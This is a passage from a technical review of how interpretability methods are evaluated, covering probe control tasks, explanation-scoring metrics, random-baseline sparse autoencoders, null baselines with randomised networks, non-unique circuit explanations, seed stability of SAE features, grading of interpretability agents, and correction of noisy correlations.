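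One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A control probe can then learn only which positions usually succeed. The real probes beat these control probes in all 50 cases at the layers studied, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is more than position alone can explain.

The control only works if a probe can do well on it by using the suspected shortcut. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs, which would allow every occurrence of a word to get its own random tag. No probe could predict such tags for new occurrences, however good it was at memorising. Control accuracy would then be about the same for every probe, and selectivity would be accuracy minus a constant.

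*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy, a probe's accuracy on random labels, depends only on the probe and not on the representation. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite. Results from ELMo's two layers also suggest that the representation matters, because the same linear probe did better on random tags when it could read the word's identity more easily. Low selectivity might mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the layer makes words easy to recognise.

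### Explanations with too few or too many labels

A written explanation needs a different negative test, because there is usually no probe to train. The simulation score that Bills and colleagues introduced is a correlation. If a is the actual activation at a token and c the predicted one, the score is

correlation = average of (a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

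The score ignores the scale of the predictions, so a scorer model that predicts every activation twice too high loses nothing.

Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that nearly all the other scores also depend on just two lists of numbers. The first contains the unit's activation on each input. The second contains the degree to which the explanation's concept is present in each input, according to labelled data, human raters or a model. They wrote 19 existing evaluation methods in this form, which let them compare 18 metrics on the same data. Methods can still differ in the source of the second list, in the choice of inputs, and in whether they score whole inputs or single tokens or pixels.

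Their "pets" neuron is active on three of six animal pictures (two dogs and a cat). As the first section explained, recall cannot separate "pet" from "animal". Precision, the share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron, gives a perfect score to the narrower labels "dog" and "cat". The intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard overlap, is the number of pictures that both have the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It gives a perfect score of 1 only to the correct label, "pet", while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5.

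Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that do not depend on the particular concept. Each test starts with the best available concept for a neuron and its correct labels:

- The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific.
- The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too general.

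A metric gets credit for a neuron if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, it must get credit on more than 90% of neurons in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings, including image classifiers and language models. These are the percentages for some of the metrics on real neurons:

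| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | yes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | yes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | yes |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | no |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | no |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | no |
| Rank correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | no |

AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. Of the 18 metrics, only the five marked "yes" passed. Two others were borderline.

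Recall fails for a simple reason. It only looks at the inputs that activate the neuron, and extra labels on other inputs cannot change it. AUC does look at the other inputs, but a rare feature has so many of them that a few wrong labels barely matter. Suppose a neuron is active on a share g of inputs, exactly those with the concept, and the extra-labels test doubles the labels. A share g / (1 − g) of the inactive inputs now has a wrong label. Each of these inputs ties with the active ones instead of ranking below them, so

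AUC = 1 − g / (2 × (1 − g))

The same reasoning gives the other scores of this overly general explanation:

| Metric | Neuron active on 10% of inputs | Neuron active on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.944 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.67 | 0.71 |

AUC falls noticeably when an explanation of a common feature is too broad, but it hardly changes when the feature is rare. Most SAE latents are rare, and the detection score that many researchers use for them is an AUC. If a latent is active on 0.1% of passages, and its explanation covers all of those but fits 10% of all passages, the explanation is a hundred times too broad, yet its AUC is still 0.95. Its correlation, computed over all passages, would be 0.09.

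Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra labels with those of real broader categories, and the results were essentially the same. This test addresses the concern that random changes to the labels may be artificial, since real explanations go wrong in more meaningful ways.

### Sampling only the top and random inputs

Correlation passes both tests when computed on a random sample of inputs. But running a language model on every token takes a lot of compute, and a random sample would contain few tokens that activate a rare feature, so Bills and colleagues took part of their sample from the inputs that activate the neuron most and the rest at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation passed the missing-labels test on only 87.8% of real neurons and the extra-labels test on only 60.3%.

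The distortion can be large. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.2% of inputs, and an explanation fits all of those but is twenty times too broad, fitting 4% of inputs in total. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between the neuron and the explanation is 0.22. In the mixed sample, all 25 top inputs fit the explanation and typically only one of the 25 random inputs does, so the correlation is a nearly perfect 0.96.

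The mixed sample makes correlation behave more like recall, because half the inputs come from the tiny group on which the neuron is active. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues had found fairly low F1 for some of the very high-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues. They add that a researcher can keep the mixed sample if she corrects for the oversampling. In the example above, she would give each top input much less weight, in proportion to how heavily she oversampled that group.

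### Neurons whose concept is known

The label tests show only that a score moves in the right direction. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether the metrics can be used to identify the right explanation among many. They used units with a known function, mostly neurons in the last layer of a classifier, each of which is meant to signal one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how well each metric ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.

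Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). AUC scored 0.77, recall 0.67, and correlation on the mixed sample 0.66. Rank correlation scored lowest at 0.09, because it depends mostly on the order of the many inputs that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron.

The five metrics that passed the label tests ranked highest, but some that failed were close behind. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1. Most of the wrong explanations were probably about unrelated concepts, which precision can easily reject, rather than narrower versions of the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that neurons in the last layer may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers usually want to explain.

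These comparisons all estimate a metric's diagnosticity, the chance that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. A metric that scores explanations at random has a diagnosticity of 0.5. Recall would get 0.5 on the extra-labels pairs, since it scores both explanations equally. Without noise, AUC would get 1 on the same pairs, because its score always drops a little. The tests of Oikarinen and colleagues are stricter because they don't count drops of 0.001 or less.

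The stricter rule makes sense when scores are noisy. The detection scores on Pythia from the earlier section had a typical error of about 0.05. If the scores of two explanations had independent errors of this size and truly differed by 0.0005, the better explanation would get the higher AUC 50.3% of the time. Diagnosticity therefore depends on the noise as well as the metric. It also depends on which pairs the researcher compares, because almost any metric can distinguish "dog" from "tax law".

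### SAEs with random parts

For an SAE, a researcher can build a wrong answer by keeping part of it random. An SAE has an encoder, whose weights determine when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds each latent's direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with three restrictions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when latents are active stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the directions learn.
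- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They distrusted the usual scores because, in the previous section's test with planted features, three of four SAE designs explained most of the variance but recovered few features. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, each at two levels of sparsity, and took the results as confirmation. But explained variance and feature recovery ranked those eight SAEs in the same order except for one swapped neighbouring pair. So explained variance can be a good guide to feature recovery in one synthetic setting and badly misleading in another. Matryoshka SAEs also came last at recovery, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best on the same benchmark. The two studies measured recovery differently and may also have used different training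 settings.

The main experiment used real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. These are the averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design with 160 active latents, using the version of each random baseline that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main comparisons:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
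| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini also explained 200 latents from each SAE and used the explanations to sort 50 activating passages from 50 non-activating ones. It was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. For the SAE with a frozen encoder, it was right more than 70% of the time on about 30% of the latents.

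Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline is close on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on RAVEL but scores 0.13 lower on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder is the best of the three baselines on probing but scores far lower than the trained SAE on RAVEL. In their significance tests, the trained SAE was better in 41 of 60 comparisons on RAVEL and single-latent probing, even with only three seeds.

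How good a score is also depends on what random guessing or no edit would achieve. Random guessing scores 0.5 on single-latent probing. On RAVEL, an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5, because leaving the other facts alone counts for half of the score. By that standard, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor rather than competitive. On layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. The baselines match the trained SAE mainly because none of the SAEs do much better than no edit.

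Researchers should randomise the part of the SAE that the score depends on. Probing and the explanation score use only the encoder, which can still learn useful patterns when the decoder is frozen, so a small drop in these scores is not surprising. Freezing the encoder is the fairer test. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps 62% of the trained SAE's single-latent probing accuracy above chance, compared with 87% for the frozen-decoder SAE. Even 62% is high for random detectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

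Training can turn the "random" directions of the soft-frozen decoder a long way towards real features, so a high score for them doesn't prove that the score ignores what the SAE learned. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of one of the decoder's directions is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but this only excludes full alignment.

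A stricter version of the same baseline is more convincing. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores seem to depend little on how closely the directions match the features. A good RAVEL or probing score alone is therefore not enough to show that an SAE found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each score separately.

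### Dead salmons

A researcher can randomise the network instead of the instrument that measures it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

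The paper repeats this with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper cites similar results for other instruments, including work by Heap and colleagues, who found seemingly interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers.

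If a researcher tests 200 correlations at the 5% level, about ten will pass by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. The probe is a harder problem, because its accuracy may be well above chance and remain so after any correction.

For such cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with B randomised ones. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

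p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If a trained network beats all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper reports that, for probing, this test removes some false discoveries and greatly reduces the apparent effects. But it also calls beating a random network a low bar. If every random network scored 0.70 and the trained one scored 0.71, the difference would be statistically significant but too small to matter much.

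A random network is also not really comparable to a dead salmon. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, but a random network still processes its input, so different words produce different activations. Averaged over a review, these activations form a scrambled record of which words it contains, and words like "awful" predict the sentiment. The probe's success therefore shows that the sentiment can be read from the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent it.

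Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe on that network identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo's own layers, which shows how much information from its input a random network can preserve. Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's removes this inherited information along with any false findings. The difference estimates what training added rather than what the activations contain.

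*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null baselines, and the right one depends on the claim:

- Shuffled labels test whether the activations are related to the property at all.
- Random weights in a single block test whether that block's training matters.
- A partly trained copy of the network helps to show when in training the property became readable.
- A random rotation of the activations tests whether individual neurons are special.

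A rotation would be useless as a null baseline for an ordinary linear probe, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can reach the same accuracy with rotated weights. But if "neuron 41 detects French" is true, the effect should disappear when a rotation mixes neuron 41 with all the others. Most of these baselines take little compute, since they reuse stored activations or need only one more run of the network.

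### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary conditions. A metric that fails them should not be used alone, but one that passes may still be bad. Cosine similarity passes both tests, yet adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes it. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0 on four inputs, and only the first contains the concept. The cosine similarity is 1. If all four activations rise by 1, it drops to 0.76, although the explanation is as good as before. The correlation stays at 1, because it subtracts the means first.

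The label tests also start from correct labels. In practice a language model usually decides where the concept is present, and a sound formula does not correct that model's mistakes or make the score repeatable. The simulation score is a correlation, and correlation is the best metric in these tests, but van der Ben and colleagues found that the score hardly repeats on a new sample of passages.

A score can also pass a negative test and still rank good answers incorrectly. In Chanin's audit, spurious correlation removal (SCR) detected the degraded SAEs but ranked a perfect SAE below some imperfect ones. Negative tests compare a reasonable answer with a ruined one, but most researchers need to choose between two reasonable ones.

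Failing a negative test can also be harmless. The sparse probing score did not change when Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions, yet it tracked the planted features best. It was not designed to measure whether a latent's direction matches its activations. Researchers need a score that falls when the directions are wrong if they want to steer with the latents, but not if they only want to detect a concept.

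## The view that a trained model may have no single true answer

Researchers who hold the fourth view suspect that trained networks often have contradictory explanations that pass every test equally well. Negative tests can still reject bad explanations, but comparing a measurement with a single "ground truth" would be a mistake in such cases, because it would count one acceptable answer as wrong for differing from another.

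Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. If we can observe only that x + y = 10, then x is not identifiable, because it could be 3 or 7 and observing the sum again doesn't help. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted standards.

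### One network, two circuits

Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has four hidden neurons, which replace any negative result with 0:

p = a − b, q = b − a, s = a + b, t = a + b − 1

Its output is p + q + s − 2t, and it answers "yes" if the output is above 0.5.

| a, b | p | q | s | t | Full output | Only p and q | Only s and t |
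|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes neurons s and t, p and q still give the right answer every time. If she deletes p and q instead, s and t still give the right answer every time. Both pairs are circuits with zero error, but they share no neurons and use different algorithms. The pair p and q checks for "a but not b" or "b but not a", while s and t check for "at least one, but not both".

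A stricter test copies a neuron's activation from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of input pairs that pass is called intervention interchange accuracy. For example, suppose the input is 1, 0 and p is set to 0, its value on the input 0, 0. The first algorithm now predicts "no", but s keeps the output at 1, which means "yes". Swapping p gives the predicted output for only 13 of the 16 input pairs, and swapping s, which tests the second algorithm, does so for 14. The test correctly rejects both explanations, because the full network runs both algorithms in parallel.

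### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues looked for networks where even the stricter test leaves several explanations standing. They trained very small networks on logic functions such as XOR, so that they could search exhaustively, and they did this in two directions:

- Starting from circuits, they kept every circuit with zero error and listed all the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations.
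- Starting from algorithms, they took formulas for the function and searched for neurons that matched a formula's intermediate steps with perfect interchange accuracy.

One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 perfect circuits. These had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. A search in the other direction, starting from only two formulas, found 159 perfect placements in the network, including some for each formula.

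As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

There are fewer genuinely different explanations than these numbers suggest, because the search, as described, doesn't exclude circuits that add unnecessary parts to a smaller perfect circuit. In the four-neuron example above, six sets of neurons compute XOR perfectly, but four of them just add neurons to one of the two pairs.

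Many of the readings also differ only in where they put a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. In half of them, a certain neuron computes "not both", with a cut-off at −0.003, and in the other half it computes "neither", with a cut-off at 0.321. Judging from these cut-offs, the neuron's activation is high when neither input is on, intermediate when one is on, and low when both are. Saying that the activation falls as more inputs turn on would cover both readings, but the study only allowed gates with two values.

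Some of the algorithms are also nearly the same. Of the four formulas that fit that network, one is "a or b, and not both" and another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same statement with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps. These two formulas use the same neurons.

Some ambiguity remains despite these objections. In the same network, either of two neurons can be taken to represent "a or b" with perfect interchange accuracy. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause of the ambiguity.

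### SAEs from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find a unique set of features by training them on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

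Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The overlap depended heavily on the settings, and was lower for larger SAEs and higher with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of a different design, had found an overlap of more than 90%.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One had the explanation "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87, even though its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. But on average, latents that appeared in more SAEs had better explanations.

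When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents were in only one. The figure would be about 1% if the model had one definite list of features, too long for any SAE, and each SAE were equally likely to find any feature on it. An overlap of 42% between two SAEs would then mean that each covers 42% of the list, so a latent in one SAE would be missing from all eight others with a probability of 0.58⁸. So either some features are extremely unlikely to be found, or many latents are products of a single training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

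### Consistency as a goal

Song and colleagues see the disagreement between seeds as a flaw that better SAEs can avoid. They argue that if features change with every run, researchers have to explain them all again, and that researchers already assume features are stable when they use them for tasks such as steering a model.

Song and colleagues treat two SAEs as equivalent if their directions differ only in order and scale. They measure how close two SAEs come to this with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). This is the matched similarity from the tests with planted features, except that it pairs one SAE's latents with another's instead of with the true features. Equivalent SAEs score 1, and they report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations.

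This conflicts with the 30% less than it seems to, because PW-MCC is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose report the share of latents above a threshold. If a third of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest were just below 0.7, the average would be about 0.80, but only a third of the latents would be above the threshold. The two papers do disagree about TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than the standard kind and Song and colleagues found more stable.

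Song and colleagues rely partly on the planted-feature test in which TopK SAEs scored 0.97. The test used only 16 features in eight dimensions, a space so small that 16 random directions would score about 0.6 after pairing. Standard SAEs reached a similarity of 0.63 to the planted features, hardly better than chance, while the TopK result is clearly above chance. The chance score is much lower in the larger spaces of language models, so it cannot explain the 0.80.

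Song and colleagues also cite a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose that each activation uses at most k latents, that different combinations of k latents always give different activations, and that reconstruction is perfect. Then two dictionaries that fit a suitable set of activations must be the same apart from order and scale. For n latents, the theorem uses a set of this size:

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from n)²

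With 16 latents and three active, this is 3 × 560², or 940,800 activations. The experiment succeeded with 50,000, so the theorem's number is not a practical minimum. For a real SAE, however, that number is astronomically large, and real SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible even with more features than dimensions, but not that a particular language model has one.

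A high PW-MCC is also harder to interpret if the runs weren't independent. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialized every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, so two of those SAEs may agree partly because they shared a seed.

### Similar predictions, different explanations

Networks that predict something about equally well can also lead to different explanations of it. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used six image networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept each network fixed and trained a small readout on its activations ten times, with different seeds and data splits.

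They first estimated the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the human ratings that any model could be expected to reach. The pictures had ratings from 25 people, and the average ratings from two random halves of this group correlated at 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.67 for the full group, so the ceiling is √0.67, or 0.82. The networks' predictions also vary between training runs, with reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.91. By the attenuation formula, this variation lowers the ceiling for a single trained network to between 0.74 and 0.78. The actual correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

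The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of a picture raise or lower the predicted rating. With Grad-CAM, which computes the map from gradients, maps from retrained readouts of the same network correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. Maps from different networks agreed much less. With a second method, which masks small patches of the picture, the correlation between networks was near zero on average, except for a correlation of 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs.

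The contrast is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Retraining only the readout leaves the rest of the network identical, which limits how much the maps could differ. The masking method was too slow to repeat for every readout, so its reliability within a network is unknown. The near-zero correlations could therefore come from noise or from real disagreement.

Two results suggest that the networks also use partly different information. After adjustment for ratings of picture quality, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. Averaging the predictions of all six networks raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73.

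But the six sets of heat maps describe six different networks, and each set could be correct for its own network. They conflict only as accounts of what people look at when they judge a picture, which is what Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to learn. Their results are a good reason not to infer human reasoning from one successful model, but they are not evidence that any one network lacks a single correct explanation.

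### Grading agents against published answers

Researchers also assume a single right answer when they grade AI agents by whether the agents reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that humans had already analysed. They told the agent which components were in each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent designed its own experiments, in an average of 4.5 rounds, and then described each component's role. GPT-5 matched each description to one of the roles in the published analysis, and the agent got credit if the analysis had given the component that same role.

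The agent seemed competitive with the human analyses, but it did no better than a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the grades.

One concern is memorization. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects and say what each does, and GPT-5 also recalled parts of it. To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so the agent used the evidence. Accuracy barely dropped at lower levels, but this does not prove that the agent was relying on memory there. If a token's probability is 0.9 and the scrambled value is close to zero, an equal mixture still gives about 0.45, which could easily be the highest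 probability on the list.

Guessing from superficial cues is another problem. Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one for a task that involves tracking which object is in which box. The published analyses also have only two to seven roles each, so a random guess can often be right. For the greater-than circuit, which has two roles, it would be right half the time.

The published answers can also be incomplete. An earlier study had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This doesn't quite refute the label, because the earlier study was about one task and 42% is still a strong tendency. But an agent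 that accurately reported a partial pattern could lose credit for it.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of this change as the distance between heads and computed a silhouette score for a grouping. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

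| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups are clearly better than random ones, but even they are not well separated. In three of the five tasks, the agent's best run scored higher than the published groups. Picking the best of fifteen runs inflates the agent's score, but grading only against the published groups would have counted the agent's differences from them as mistakes.

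### What reliability means when there are several right answers

When a question about a model has several right answers, a researcher can still measure properties that all the acceptable explanations share, or accept any answer from a set. If x + y = 10, for example, we know the sum even though we cannot determine x. Similarly, we can test whether the four-neuron network still computes XOR without p and q, even though there is no single answer to which pair computes it.

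For SAEs, the set could contain all the ways to divide the same subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. In a synthetic model, SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the same subspace but split it into different latents.

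Suppose one SAE covers a four-dimensional subspace with four perpendicular directions, and another covers it with these four:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The coordinates refer to the first SAE's directions. The two SAEs describe the same subspace, but every latent in one has a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every latent in the other. PW-MCC is therefore 0.5, and no latent counts as shared at the 0.7 threshold.

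A researcher needs to decide what counts as equivalent before comparing runs, since otherwise she could excuse any disagreement by calling the results equivalent afterwards. A very broad definition is also useless. For example, if two SAEs count as equivalent when their latents span the same subspace, then any two whose latents span the whole activation space agree perfectly, whatever they have learned.

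Reliability coefficients can be misleading in such cases. Suppose a circuit search on the four-neuron network returns p and q for half of random seeds, and s and t for the other half. Each neuron scores 1 if it is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Over many seeds, every neuron averages 0.5, so the target values do not vary between neurons and the reliability is zero, even though every circuit the search found was perfect. If the researcher fixes a seed that returns p and q, the reliability is 1, and s and t look irrelevant.

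Averaging more runs, the usual remedy for noise, would give all four neurons a score of 0.5, which describes neither circuit. Adding prompts can help distinguish sampling noise from a model with several right answers. If the cause is noise, the circuits should converge as she adds prompts. If there are several right answers, the runs should keep finding the same few circuits, each of which also works on the prompts used to find the others. The greater-than circuits from the earlier section, which were dissimilar but about equally accurate, might be such a case.

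Having several answers is most dangerous when a researcher wants to claim that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features could show that the model will never lie. A single SAE cannot show this if an SAE trained with another seed would find features that the first one missed. Circuits have the same problem. If someone deleted p and q to stop the four-neuron network from computing XOR, the network would still give the right answer every time.

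## Whether a noisy correlation can be corrected

Simulation and detection scores on Pythia-160M have reliabilities of only about 0.12 and 0.18 when the sample of passages changes. If the two scores correlate at 0.10 across 240 features, the attenuation formula implies that noise has multiplied the true correlation by √(0.12 × 0.18), or 0.147. Dividing by 0.147 to correct for this raises the estimated correlation from a negligible 0.10 to a strong 0.68.

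The argument for dividing is that the observed correlation is wrong in a known direction. But the reliabilities are themselves estimates, often too poor to divide by, and division also magnifies every other error. With 240 features, the observed correlation has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13. Dividing by 0.147 widens that to ±0.87, even if both reliabilities are exactly right.

### Corrected correlations above one

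Li and Ni tried the correction on two scores that measure how hard a training image is to classify. EL2N is the size of the classifier's error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of about 500 training images each. Within each class, they averaged each score over two training seeds, correlated the two averages, and divided by the square root of the product of the two estimated reliabilities. The corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

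The corrected correlation of 24,000 is an artefact. When the product of the two reliabilities was below 10⁻⁹, including when it was negative, Li and Ni replaced it with 10⁻⁹. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.76 by √10⁻⁹ gives about 24,000.

Near-zero reliabilities also cannot explain most of the 70 corrected correlations above 1. Li and Ni tested whether each reliability was distinguishable from zero, and only three classes failed. With 500 images and their settings, an estimate must exceed about 0.06 to pass, so in at least 67 of the 70 classes both estimates were higher than that. No true correlation exceeds 1, so a correction that erred equally often in both directions would give values above 1 in fewer than half of the classes. More than half had such values, so something probably pushed them up.

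One possible explanation is a shift common to all the images of a class, which lowers the one-way ICC but not the correlation. The researcher then corrects for noise that did not weaken the correlation. The other is that both scores came from the same training runs, so they shared errors. Li and Ni offer the per-class values only as an illustration, partly for this reason.

### Errors that two scores share

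Suppose two scores measure unrelated properties, so their true correlation is 0. Each has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, so its reliability is 0.5. Because a researcher computes both scores from the same written explanation, their errors correlate at 0.5.

The covariance between the scores is 0.5, all of it from the errors, so the corrected correlation should be zero. Each score has a total variance of 2, so the observed correlation is 0.5 / 2, or 0.25. The correction divides this by √(0.5 × 0.5), which doubles it to 0.50.

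More generally, if the errors correlate at c, the corrected value is on average about

r + c × √((1 − ρ_x)(1 − ρ_y) / (ρ_x × ρ_y))

where r is the true correlation. Perfect knowledge of the reliabilities would not remove the second term, because a reliability describes how much noise each score has, not whether two scores have the same noise. Averaging more replicates shrinks the term but does not remove it. In a simulation by Li and Ni with two seeds and a single-seed reliability of 0.5, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate, as the formula predicts.

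Shared errors can also push a correlation down. Li and Ni simulated objects moving through space, added noise to each recorded position, and tested whether an object that moves one way tends to keep going. If one position is recorded too far to the right, the step into it looks too long and the step out of it looks too short, so consecutive steps seem to reverse direction. Estimates from a single recording were off by 0.44 on average. Comparing a step in one recording with the next step in an independent recording of the same path, and then correcting for noise, reduced the average error to 0.0007.

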